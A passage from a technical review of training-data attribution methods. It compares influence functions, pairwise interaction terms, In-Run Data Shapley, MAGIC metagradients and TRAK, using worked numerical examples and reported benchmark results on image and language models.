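They chose groups that should be hard for an additive method. To build each group, they drew one training example at random and added the examples whose model outputs were closest to its own. They used 50 groups per combination, each with 400 members, or 100 for the small concrete dataset. They retrained the model from scratch without each group, recorded the change in average loss on held-out test data, and computed the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes. All groups for a given combination were the same size, so differences in size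 could not raise the correlation, as they may have in Koh and colleagues' regression tests.

The influence function's correlation was strong on MNIST and near zero in the harder settings. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest correlation in all six settings, with gains of up to 0.67. Heo and colleagues also tested the second-order term of Basu and colleagues, which corrects the parameter shift and keeps the target linear. Adding it in place of the pairwise term gave unstable results. Adding both terms either changed the correlation little compared with the pairwise term alone or made it substantially worse. TRAK and TracIn, which sums gradient similarities over saved checkpoints, did about as well as the influence function.

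The network results use EK-FAC with a damping of 0.01, but the choice of damping probably does not explain the gain, because the pairwise method's correlation on MNIST and FashionMNIST stayed nearly constant as the damping varied from 0.005 to 0.1.

### The second-order term that the method leaves out

The full second-order expansion also includes g_f·v, which corrects the parameter shift and is of the same order as the pairwise term. The ten-point regression shows what can happen when this correction is left out. For the test point at (1, 0), g_f is the fitted slope, 0.75, and the loss before any removal is 0.281.

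| Estimate of the change in test loss | Without A | Without B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.094 | −0.117 | B |
| With target curvature only | −0.086 | −0.105 | B |
| With corrected shift only | −0.141 | −0.132 | A |
| Full second order | −0.133 | −0.120 | A |
| Retraining | −0.156 | −0.118 | A |

The pairwise term leaves the groups in the wrong order and moves both estimates further from the true values. For A, it adds 0.008, while the omitted term would subtract 0.047, about six times as much. The points in A supply half of the curvature of the training loss, so the influence function's main error is in its estimate of the parameter shift, which the pairwise term does not correct.

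The two terms oppose each other here because removing either group lowers the test loss. The remaining points constrain the slope less, so it moves further than predicted. This lowers the loss more, but the loss also flattens as it approaches its minimum, which limits the drop. If the removal had raised the loss instead, the longer shift and the loss's upward curvature would both have made the increase larger. In a one-parameter regression, keeping only the pairwise term therefore moves the estimate in the right direction for helpful groups but may move it in the wrong direction for harmful ones. With many parameters, the signs can vary more.

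Heo and colleagues leave out the correction to the shift because it relies on a second derivative that may be ill-conditioned in non-convex models. The derivative is taken along the path that the trained parameters follow as the group's weight changes, and for a neural network that path need not be smooth. The target, by contrast, is a smooth function of the parameters. Heo and colleagues also cite the weak neural-network results of Basu and colleagues as support, and argue that a correction to the shift lacks the pairwise structure that makes κ easy to interpret.

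The smoothness argument is reasonable, but it also applies to the first-order shift u, because u is the first derivative along the same path. Small Hessian eigenvalues don't clearly favour either term, because both apply the inverse Hessian twice. Pairwise structure isn't unique to κ, since the term of Basu and colleagues is also a sum over pairs, but their term is harder to interpret because each entry combines the gradient of one example with the Hessian of another.

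The experiments do not show whether the omitted part is harmful or just hard to estimate. The alternative term that Heo and colleagues tested ignores the third derivatives of the training loss, so adding it to the pairwise term does not give the full second-order formula for a classifier or a network. In one of the six settings, a regularised logistic regression, the Hessian was computed exactly and the parameters follow a smooth path, but the combination still did not beat the pairwise term alone.

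The choice of target may explain more of these results. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss is close to zero. If the test data resemble the training data and the model has overfitted little, the gradient of the average test loss is also small. Both g_f·u and g_f·v contain that gradient, but the pairwise term, ½uᵀH_f u, does not, so it can be the largest of the three even for a small group. Almost any substantial shift away from the trained parameters raises the average loss, which a linear estimate cannot predict. The experiments do not test this explanation, but it would account for both the large gains and the lack of benefit from correcting the shift.

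The ten-point regression gives an extreme case when the target is the average loss on its ten training points. Then g_f is exactly zero, so the influence function predicts no effect from removing either group. The pairwise term predicts that the loss increases by 0.013 for A and 0.020 for B, while the true increases are 0.050 and 0.026. It correctly predicts that both removals are harmful, but wrongly ranks B as more harmful because it uses the influence function's underestimate of the shift for A. The full second-order formula gives the same wrong ranking because g_f·v is also zero.

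For a single query, g_f is usually not small. Finding which documents led a language model to a particular answer is therefore closer to the example of the test point at (1, 0) than to the six experiments. The high correlations for average test loss do not show that κ would also improve the ranking for individual queries.

### Choosing examples one at a time

Redundancy matters most when someone uses influence scores to choose training data. The usual method, top-k selection, scores each candidate separately and keeps the k highest-scoring ones. Because high-scoring candidates tend to be similar, the selected set may repeat the same useful information many times.

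Heo and colleagues replace this with a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty set S and repeatedly adds the candidate i with the lowest value of

−g_f·u_i + u_SᵀH_f u_i + ½u_iᵀH_f u_i

This is the predicted change in the target from adding i to the current set. The first term favors candidates that would lower the target on their own. The second is the sum of κ between the candidate and everything already in S, and the third is the candidate's own curvature. The algorithm keeps a running total of H_f u_S, so each step takes only one dot product per remaining candidate instead of revisiting every pair.

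Suppose the target is f = ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) and the model is currently at (1, 1). Adding candidate a or its duplicate a′ would lower θ₁ by 0.6, and adding candidate b would lower θ₂ by 0.5. The first-order scores of a, a′ and b are −0.6, −0.6 and −0.5, so top-2 selection takes both copies of a. Together they push θ₁ past its best value of 0 to −0.2, and the target falls by only 0.48. The greedy algorithm also starts with a, which has a score of −0.42. The score of a′ then becomes −0.6 + 0.36 + 0.18 = −0.06, while b has a score of −0.375, so the algorithm selects b next. Adding a and b lowers the target by 0.795.

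Omitting g_f·v is less of a problem in this use. Adding helpful examples to the training set adds curvature to the training loss, so the parameters typically move less than the first-order shift. This smaller movement reduces the examples' benefit, as does the curvature of the target. Without g_f·v, the penalty for redundancy is therefore too small, but it usually has the right sign.

The pairwise method worked as expected on small models. Heo and colleagues selected between 500 and 5,000 images from 5,000 MNIST or FashionMNIST images, then trained an MLP from scratch on the selection. The pairwise method gave lower test losses than random selection and every other influence-based method they compared. Top-k selection by the influence function did worse than random selection. When selecting few images, it chose from only a few classes, while the pairwise method covered the classes about as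 evenly as random selection. The parameter-shift correction of Basu and colleagues improved on the influence function but still did worse than random selection at most selection sizes.

### Selecting instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B

In the largest experiment, Heo and colleagues selected data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, from a pool of about 270,000 instruction-response examples. They first fine-tuned the model on 13,534 random examples and computed compressed gradients at that point. For each of seven tasks, they then used validation data to select another 13,534 examples, 5% of the pool, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on those examples alone.

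They compared the algorithm with random selection and four other methods. Additive influence ranks the examples by the same influence scores without the pairwise term. LESS uses the cosine similarity between training and target gradients, while RDS+ and NV-Embed compare representations of the texts. The table gives percentage scores averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | ECQA | SQuAD | Average |
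|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 90.03 | 56.46 | 77.50 | 69.85 | 75.76 | 63.00 |
| Additive influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 88.72 | 48.66 | 77.38 | 69.52 | 76.92 | 57.31 |
| LESS | 41.83 | 8.82 | 90.11 | 62.11 | 77.40 | 71.19 | 76.73 | 61.17 |
| RDS+ | 58.44 | 24.65 | 88.70 | 52.19 | 75.14 | 70.88 | 57.60 | 61.09 |
| NV-Embed | 57.97 | 8.43 | 89.01 | 53.94 | 75.13 | 71.75 | 76.52 | 61.82 |
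| Pairwise influence | 52.69 | 30.94 | 90.44 | 63.43 | 79.39 | 71.17 | 79.87 | 66.85 |

The pairwise method had the best score on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all seven. Additive influence scored below random selection on six, although the gap on PIQA was smaller than the variation between seeds. The pairwise method did not have the best score on ECQA, where it and three other methods scored within a point of one another, or on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Heo and colleagues suggest that the narrow format of GSM8K favours methods that simply retrieve similar texts.

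The comparison with additive influence is well controlled because the two methods share the same gradients and the same fine-tuning. The extra selection step took only about 50 seconds per task, compared with roughly 31 GPU-hours for the whole selection procedure. The average gain of 9.5 points is large for so little added computation.

Interactions between examples may not have produced the whole gain. The algorithm also includes each candidate's own curvature term, ½κ(i, i), which penalises examples with very large shifts and could be part of an additive score. LESS, like additive influence, has no pairwise term, but it divides each gradient by its length, and it scored 22 points higher than additive influence on GSM8K. The two methods differ in other ways too, but a few examples with unusually large gradients may partly explain why additive influence failed. None of the methods in the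 comparison added the self-terms without the pairwise terms, or combined influence scores with a simpler diversity rule.

The formula's estimate describes a small change to the model that Heo and colleagues had already fine-tuned on random data. The final models instead started from the pretrained parameters and saw that random data only where the algorithm selected it. The results are good evidence that penalising overlap improves data selection, but they do not show that the predicted changes in the target were accurate.

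### The same term inside one training step

In-Run Data Shapley has a similar pairwise term, derived from the Shapley value in cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a total among participants according to what each one adds, averaged over the possible groups it could join. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) apply it separately to each step of gradient descent. They consider how much the loss on a validation example would change if only a given part of the training batch contributed to the step, for any such part.

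With learning rate η, example z moves the parameters by −ηg_z. Expanding the validation loss to second order gives each example in the batch the value

−η g_val·g_z + ½η² g_zᵀH_val Σ g_j

where g_val and H_val are the gradient and Hessian of the validation loss, and the sum runs over the whole batch, including z. The second part is half the sum of κ between z and every member of the batch, with −ηg in place of the influence function's shift. Each interaction is divided equally between the two examples involved. An example's score is the total of its values over all the steps in which it appeared.

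Within one step, the parameter shift is exactly the sum of the examples' separate contributions, so this expansion has no counterpart to g_f·v and omits no second-order term. But it still gives each example a single score. Interactions affect how much credit each example receives, but summing the scores to predict a group's effect is still an additive method.

In tests with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the extra term made the approximation of each step more accurate. Wang and colleagues compared the formulas' estimates with the actual loss changes for random parts of a batch. At a learning rate of 0.001, the relative error was generally below 5% for the first-order formula and below 2% for the second-order one. At 0.0001, the errors were generally below 10% and 4%, respectively. They attribute the higher relative errors at the smaller learning rate to the tiny loss changes in the denominator.

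The ranking of documents changed much less. Wang and colleagues rewrote training documents and checked where each original ranked among about 320,000 documents by contribution to the loss on its rewritten version. For heavy paraphrases, the average rank was 32.3 with first-order scores and 32 with second-order scores. For new texts on a similar topic, it was 145.6 with first-order scores and 141.6 with second-order scores. The influence function, computed only for the model's last linear layer, gave average ranks of 39.3 for the paraphrases and 292 for the new texts.

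In another test, they measured how over-represented the validation text's source was among the 1,000 highest-scoring documents. A value of 1 means that the source is no more common among them than in the whole dataset. The second-order term raised the value from 14.5 to 18.9 for Wikipedia and from 16.3 to 20 for Stack Exchange, but lowered it from 30.5 to 29 for GitHub. When they removed all documents with negative scores and retrained, the model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer iterations, whether they used first-order or second-order scores. Computing the second-order scores roughly doubled the training time, while computing the first-order scores added almost nothing to it.

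The training data could still have contained a lot of redundancy, despite the small effect on rankings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra term reduces the value of an example with many copies in the training set, but the sum covers only one batch, which held 16 sequences in these experiments. Copies of a document in a large corpus will rarely land in the same batch. If one copy appears early in training and another later, the second usually has a smaller gradient because the model has already learnt from the first, so the earlier copy gets more of the credit. If the earlier copy were removed, the model would learn more from the later one, but the scores don't reflect this because they use the gradients from the original run.

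## Differentiating through the whole training run

In-Run Data Shapley scores each training step separately, so it misses how later steps compensate for removing an example. The alternative is to follow the effect of the removal through every later step. This gives the metagradient, the exact derivative of the trained model's output with respect to the weights of its training examples.

A metagradient is first order in the data weights, so summing it over a group ignores interactions between examples. Unlike the influence function, it does not assume that training reached a minimum, and it needs no inverse Hessian. If metagradients, which are exact derivatives, predict retraining well on neural networks where influence functions do poorly, then the influence function's main fault is a wrong first derivative, and the missing higher-order terms matter less than its poor results suggest.

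### A two-step training run

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and predicts θ² for every input. The correct value is 1 for example a and 0 for example b, so the losses are ℓ_a = ½(θ² − 1)² and ℓ_b = ½θ⁴. Training starts at θ = 0.5 and takes two steps of gradient descent on the summed loss L, with learning rate η = 0.2. The target function is the final value of θ.

| Step | θ before | Gradient of L | Curvature of L | Gradient of ℓ_b | θ after |
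|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.336 | 2.32 | 0.432 | 0.667 |

Now let the weight of b fade out in both steps, and let r_t be the rate at which θ_t changes as it does. Differentiating the update rule gives a recursion:

r_{t+1} = (1 − ηH_t)·r_t + η·g_b(θ_t)

The first part is the displacement from earlier steps, which the current curvature H_t shrinks or stretches. The second part is the new displacement from removing b's gradient at this step. If a later batch contains a copy of b, the copy's curvature is part of H_t and moves the parameter some of the way back, a compensation that step-by-step scores leave out.

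The starting point does not depend on the data, so r₀ = 0. After the first step, r₁ = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. After the second, r₂ = (1 − 0.2 × 2.32) × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.432 = 0.113. Retraining without b takes θ from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.800, which is 0.133 higher than its final value with b. The influence function, which uses only the gradient and curvature at the end of the run, predicts a difference of 0.178.

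The loss here is far from quadratic, and its curvature more than doubles between the two steps. A longer run would pass through many more curvatures, and the recursion would use the one at each step. The first derivative therefore already accounts for the nonlinearity of the loss along the original path, but it omits how the path itself would change without b. Expanding to second order adds 0.018, for a total of 0.131. That 0.018 is the sum of 0.022 from the curvature lost when b is removed and −0.004 from the third derivative of the loss. These are the same two corrections that make up v in the second-order formula, now accumulated over the run.

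The omission hardly matters for a small change in the weights. If b's weight falls by a tenth, the derivative predicts a change of 0.0113, and the true change is 0.0115.

### MAGIC

The recursion can also run backwards, starting from the slope of the target at the end of training, which is 1 here. The second step contributes 0.2 × 0.432 = 0.086. Multiplying the slope by 1 − 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.536 gives the sensitivity of the final θ to θ₁, so the first step contributes 0.536 × 0.05 = 0.027. The total is again 0.113. A forward pass computes one training example's effect on every query, while a backward pass computes the scores of all training examples for one query.

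A backward pass needs the states of the training run in reverse order, but a large model's states take up too much memory to store them all. REPLAY, an algorithm that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, recomputes most of them as needed. For a run of T steps, it does about as much computation as T + T log T training steps, and its memory use grows like log T. The same chain rule covers the Adam optimiser's running averages of the gradients and their squares if they are treated as part of the state.

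Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used REPLAY for data attribution in *MAGIC*. They trained a ResNet-9 on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned two language models, the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and Gemma-2B on roughly 300,000 instruction examples. They then removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the losses on individual test examples with the predicted losses.

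With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, while two existing methods, TRAK (which replaces the network with a linear approximation) and EK-FAC influence functions, reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. Their scores stayed below 0.4 across all settings. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true losses, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

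These are the best results for any additive method on neural networks in this literature, and they are strong evidence that the usual first derivative is wrong. The comparison favours MAGIC in one respect, however. Ilyas and Engstrom retrained with the same initial parameters and data order each time, so the outcome depended only on the data weights, and MAGIC differentiates that particular run. TRAK and EK-FAC do not use the data order, and TRAK averages over several models because it aims to predict the average outcome across runs. Some of their shortfall therefore comes from a difference in what the methods aim to predict.

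### Accuracy as more data is removed

Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's LDS was nearly perfect when they removed 1% of the data and lower when they removed 20%. They attribute the decline to the curvature of the target as a function of the data weights. Fixing the seeds and computing the derivative exactly removes two of the usual causes of a low LDS, so most of the remaining error should come from this curvature. The decline is therefore the most direct available measure of what first-order scores miss.

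Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured the decline. They computed exact metagradients for 500 queries in each of two settings and retrained 300 models at each removal fraction, again with fixed seeds. The settings were a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten seeds, and a GPT-2-style model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 chunks of short children's stories and averaged over four runs.

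| LDS of exact metagradients | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2-style model | 0.995 | 0.996 |

If the predicted and true changes are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.909 means that the scores put about one in eight pairs of subsets in the wrong order. At 0.778 it is about one in five, and at 0.996 it is fewer than one in thirty. So terms beyond the first order change the ranking of many groups on CIFAR-10 when 5% of the training data is removed, but they have almost no effect on the ranking in the fine-tuned language model.

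Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and may move the parameters too little for the second-order terms to grow, whereas the image model learnt everything from the data under study. This could plausibly explain the contrast, but the two settings also differ in optimiser, architecture and dataset size, and Chen and colleagues caution against comparing them directly.

Interactions between examples may not explain the whole drop on CIFAR-10. An example's fixed score could include the second-order terms that involve only that example, as well as its average interaction with the rest of a random subset. Another additive method, with scores fitted to 5% removals, might therefore do better than 0.778 at that size.

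Squaring the correlations suggests that the scores explain about 83% of the variation when 1% of the examples are removed and 60% when 5% are removed, so the ratio of unexplained to explained variation roughly triples. If the unexplained variation came only from many unrelated pairwise interactions, the ratio would grow in proportion to the number of removed examples, by a factor of five. Part of the unexplained variation at 1% therefore probably has another source, such as small-scale roughness in how the trained model depends on the weights.

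### Why influence functions compute a different derivative

The simplest reason is unfinished training. Suppose that a model sits at a minimum, an example's weight changes slightly, and training continues for T steps with a constant Hessian. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, work out the displacement by summing the recursion. In a direction of parameter space with curvature σ, the example's gradient gets multiplied by

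(1 − (1 − ησ)^T)/σ

With positive curvature and small enough steps, this approaches 1/σ, the multiplier in the influence function, as T grows. The rate of convergence depends on σ. With η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the multipliers are as follows.

| Curvature σ | After 1,000 steps | Inverse Hessian, 1/σ | Damped, 1/(σ + 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 99.5 | 10,000 | 99 |
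| −0.005 | 130 | −200 | 200 |

In steep directions, all three agree. In a nearly flat direction, 1,000 steps cover only a hundredth of the distance to the new minimum, so the inverse Hessian overestimates the response by a factor of 100. Where the curvature is negative, its estimate has the wrong sign, because it points toward a maximum that gradient descent moves away from. Damping corrects much of this error if λ is close to 1/(ηT), which is 0.01 here. Damping can therefore approximate a limited amount of training, but one value of λ cannot reproduce a real run, in which the learning rate, the Hessian and the example's own gradient all change from step to step.

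Attribution formulas can also assume the wrong optimiser. Most assume plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removed single examples from single training steps and compared the resulting changes with the scores of an approximate unrolling method. For GPT-2, the rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.48 when the formula assumed gradient descent, and between 0.73 and 0.84 when it was derived for AdamW, with no higher-order terms added.

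Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had earlier divided the gap between influence functions and retraining into five parts. They retrained networks in a series of ways, each one step closer to what the formula assumes, and measured the distance between successive results:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters.
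- The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- The non-convergence gap arises because the trained model was not at a minimum to begin with.
- The linearisation error comes from using only a first-order expansion.
- The solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

According to Grosse and colleagues' summary, three of the five parts dominated, and these resulted from the lack of a unique optimum and from unfinished training. The linearisation error, the only higher-order part, was therefore one of the two small ones. This finding concerns single examples, so it does not show that linearisation is harmless for groups, but it is consistent with MAGIC's near-perfect scores when small amounts of training data are removed.

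Bae, Ng and colleagues concluded that influence functions estimate a more local response rather than the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues later adopted this local response as their target. Hammoudeh and Lowd's (2022) survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, reports the further claim that influence functions had looked fragile mainly because earlier tests compared them with leave-one-out retraining. This explains the low scores but doesn't help predict the effect of retraining.

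*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced SOURCE, a method that approximates differentiation through the training run. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and Hessian as stationary within each. The sum over steps then has a closed form in every segment, much like the multiplier in the table. SOURCE uses EK-FAC to approximate the Hessians. It improved on existing methods most clearly when training had not converged or had several stages. It needs several saved checkpoints but no pass through every step, so it takes much less compute than an exact metagradient for many queries.

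Influence functions and metagradients can agree in the limit, except along the flat directions of the loss. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) analyse stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate that decays towards zero at a suitable rate. If the run settles at a local minimum and some regularity conditions hold, the response r_t converges to the influence function's estimate plus a component along those flat directions, even if the loss is not convex. If the run settles at a saddle point instead, they expect the response to diverge.

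In a test of the theorem on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90% late in training, and smaller steps improved the agreement. The flat component barely affected the predictions. These results help explain why influence functions can work on small networks trained for a long time. They are less reassuring for a large language model whose training ends well before it reaches a minimum, or for a damped and factorised Hessian, which the theorem does not cover.

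### Which retrained model to predict

MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out if its training data had been different. Retraining with a new seed changes the initial parameters and data order, so the result differs even with identical data. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging exact predictions over many seeds would predict how new runs turn out on average, but each seed needs its own metagradient.

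The number of seeds needed for a stable average depends on how similar the scores are across runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, computed MAGIC scores for short stretches of training in small language models learning arithmetic. Within one run, the scores predicted the results of retraining well. But when they scored the same blocks of text with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.01 and 0.09. At a correlation of 0.05, the standard formula for the reliability of an average implies that two separate averages would each need about 76 runs to correlate at 0.8.

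An almost perfect account of one run may therefore be a poor guide to which documents matter in general. The order of the training data affects how much each document changes the model, and the metagradient includes these chance effects because they are real causes of that model's behaviour. But Lee and colleagues found that patterns among whole data types, such as which types had the most extreme scores, recurred across runs.

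Training on the same dataset can produce different models from run to run, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues ask how removing an example changes the distribution of possible models. One measure is the change in the mean, which the LDS already tests for when outcomes are averaged over seeds. They also consider the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

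The answers can differ. In a one-dimensional regression task, the example whose removal shifted the mean prediction most was not the one whose removal changed the distribution most. Removing the latter had only a modest effect on the mean but made the predictions vary far more between runs. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find examples whose removal would reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes. (The Bayesian influence function also averages over a distribution, but of parameters near one trained model.)

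On this view, a leave-one-out test may also fail mostly because of noise. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution so slightly that a method can predict the shift correctly and its predictions still correlate poorly with the results from a few retrained models.

Someone who downloads a model usually cannot rerun its training. For that case, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose further training as the standard of comparison. They train the final model further with and without an example, subtract the effect of further training alone, and average over 100 random data orders. This measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which may differ from how much the example contributed during the original training.

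They compared this standard with several gradient methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a sentiment-classification task. The methods they call first-order ignore the Hessian and compare the training and test gradients directly, so "first-order" here refers to the parameters, not the data weights. The dot product of the gradients generally agreed well with further training at the start, but the agreement weakened as training continued. For influence functions that used the curvature, agreement held steady or improved, but never reached the dot product's early peak. All the methods agreed much less with further training on the image and text models.

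The multiplier for T steps accounts for this pattern. After a few steps it is close to ηT in every direction, so curvature has little effect yet and the plain dot product is accurate. As T grows, the multiplier levels off at 1/σ in steep directions but keeps growing in flat ones, and only a method that uses the Hessian can capture this difference. The decay in accuracy is therefore a higher-order effect in the parameters, and it would appear even if the examples did not interact.

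### Reducing the cost for many queries

One metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 query, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one GPU, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But those methods take about the same time however many queries there are, while MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each one. On these figures, MAGIC loses its speed advantage between 20 and 100 queries.

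Chen and colleagues use fewer passes by combining queries. Because differentiation is linear, a single backward pass can start from any weighted sum of query gradients and return the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. With 500 queries and 50 passes, the task is to choose 50 combinations and estimate all 500 lists of scores from them. After each backward pass, a forward pass through training measures how strongly each query's scores overlap with those of the new combination. The algorithm then projects each query's list of scores onto the combinations measured so far.

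They propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE uses the main directions of variation among the query gradients and is designed to recover the scores with the least total error. SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS. It adjusts for large differences in scores between queries so that each query counts equally. The table gives their results for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed. Relative error measures how far the estimated scores are from the exact ones.

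| Method | Passes | CIFAR-10 relative error | CIFAR-10 LDS | Fine-tuned model relative error | Fine-tuned model LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.995 |

With 100 passes, MAGE recovers the CIFAR-10 scores with a relative error of 0.16, but its LDS is only 0.34. The total error depends mostly on the few queries with very large scores, so an estimate can get those right and still rank subsets badly for most of the others. SPELL ranks subsets better for most queries but is less accurate on the very large scores.

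Both methods beat the other practical ways of choosing combinations on their own objective, but they lose a lot of accuracy by using fewer passes. With a fifth of the passes, SPELL loses about half of the LDS. On CIFAR-10 with 1% removed, its LDS drops by 0.46, whereas the LDS of exact scores drops by 0.13 when the removal grows from 1% to 5%. When there are many queries and limited compute, errors in the first derivative are still a much larger problem than the missing interactions.

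### Rough training runs and large removals

A derivative is useful only if the trained model depends smoothly on the data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom note that with many standard training procedures it does not. A tiny change in one data weight can then greatly change the rest of the run, and the exact derivative describes only the response to changes far smaller than removing an example. No additive method can work well in such a case.

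Fixing this requires changing how the model is trained. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside the square root in Adam's update, mainly to keep the metagradient from growing too large. One can also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then omit the effect of the data seen in those steps. The results for MAGIC therefore apply to training procedures that have been made smooth, and finding such a procedure can take work.

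Longer runs are even harder to differentiate through. Lee and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch for 30,518 steps on web text and synthetic arithmetic. As they differentiated backwards, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even the lower rate compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, well beyond the range of 32-bit floating point, and 44.7% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the metagradient at each step kept all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. With just 12 retrained models per seed, neither value was distinguishable from chance.

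Attribution worked over shorter stretches of training. In a 152-million-parameter model, the median LDS was at least 0.86 in each of four 100-step windows and at least 0.99 in three of them. The windows ranged from before the model could solve the held-out arithmetic problems to when it solved most of them. In the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when a window was extended to 400 steps, although the batch size also changed. Attribution over a 100-step window can measure a document's effect during those steps, but not its contribution to the final model.

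Deng and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the learning rate rose and as more training steps remained after the removal. For a small image network, the rank correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.21 at 0.001. They attribute the remaining error mainly to the first-order expansion. But their scores build on a method that approximates the Hessian, so part of the error may come from approximating the derivative.

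Interactions matter again when more data is removed. Besides their short-window experiments, Lee and colleagues continued training for eight epochs without one eighth of the data. When they removed random blocks, the model solved 148 of 200 held-out problems. When they instead removed all the worked examples, which show the arithmetic step by step in the test format, it solved none. Yet the worked examples' average score in the short windows was close to zero, because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks nearly cancelled out, so adding up the scores would have given little warning of the collapse. This is not a clean test of additivity, since the scores covered 100 steps and the deletion lasted for eight epochs. Still, near-perfect results on random 1% subsets don't guarantee accurate predictions for this kind of removal.

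## When a crude approximation still ranks examples correctly

TRAK's scores predicted the results of retraining on CIFAR-10 far less accurately than MAGIC's. TRAK's scores can still be useful, because someone looking for the few training images that most influenced a prediction only needs the right images at the top of the list. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how much error each of TRAK's approximations introduces and when the most influential examples still stand out.

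### How TRAK simplifies a network

TRAK replaces the network with a related logistic regression and computes attributions for that regression, a reduction that Rubinstein and Hopkins call heuristic. It first expresses the prediction on each example as one number, which for a classifier is the log-odds of the correct class, o = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for that class. The training loss, −log p, then equals the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−o)).

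Next, TRAK treats the output as linear in the parameters:

o_i(θ) ≈ o_i(θ̂) + a_iᵀ(θ − θ̂)

Here a_i is the gradient of the output at the trained parameters. With these gradients held fixed, fitting θ is a logistic regression with a_i as the input for example i. Because a_i has one entry for every parameter of the network, TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, φ_i, with k entries.

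It then scores each example with a Newton step in the projected regression:

ℓ_i′ · φ_qᵀK⁻¹φ_i / (1 − h_i), where K = Σ ℓ_j″φ_jφ_jᵀ

The subscript q marks the query, ℓ′ and ℓ″ are derivatives of the loss with respect to the output, and h_i is the example's leverage. Dividing by 1 − h_i is the same rescaling that corrects individual scores in ordinary regression. Park and colleagues found they could drop this denominator and set every ℓ″ to 1 without much effect on performance, so TRAK normally uses the simpler formula. It then averages the results over several trained models and sets small scores to zero.

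| Step | Information lost |
|---|---|
| Linearising the output | The output's curvature, in both the training losses and the target |
| Projecting the gradients | Parts of the gradients and the Hessian outside k random directions |
| Taking one Newton step | Third derivatives of the logistic loss |
| Simplifying the formula | Leverage, and differences in curvature between examples |
| Averaging over models | Effects specific to one training run |
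| Summing scores over a group | Interactions between examples |

The projection distorts the gradients and the Hessian within the first-order term of the Taylor series. It omits no terms, so adding higher-order terms would not correct the distortion.

### Errors that leave the ranking alone

An error's effect on the ranking depends more on how the error varies across examples than on its size. Suppose three methods estimate the effects of five training examples, whose true effects are in the second column below.

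| Example | True effect | Scaled by 0.4 | Off by 0.1 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10.0 | 4.00 | 10.1 | 3.16 |
| b | 6.0 | 2.40 | 5.9 | 2.45 |
| c | 3.1 | 1.24 | 3.0 | 1.76 |
| d | 3.0 | 1.20 | 3.1 | 1.73 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.71 |

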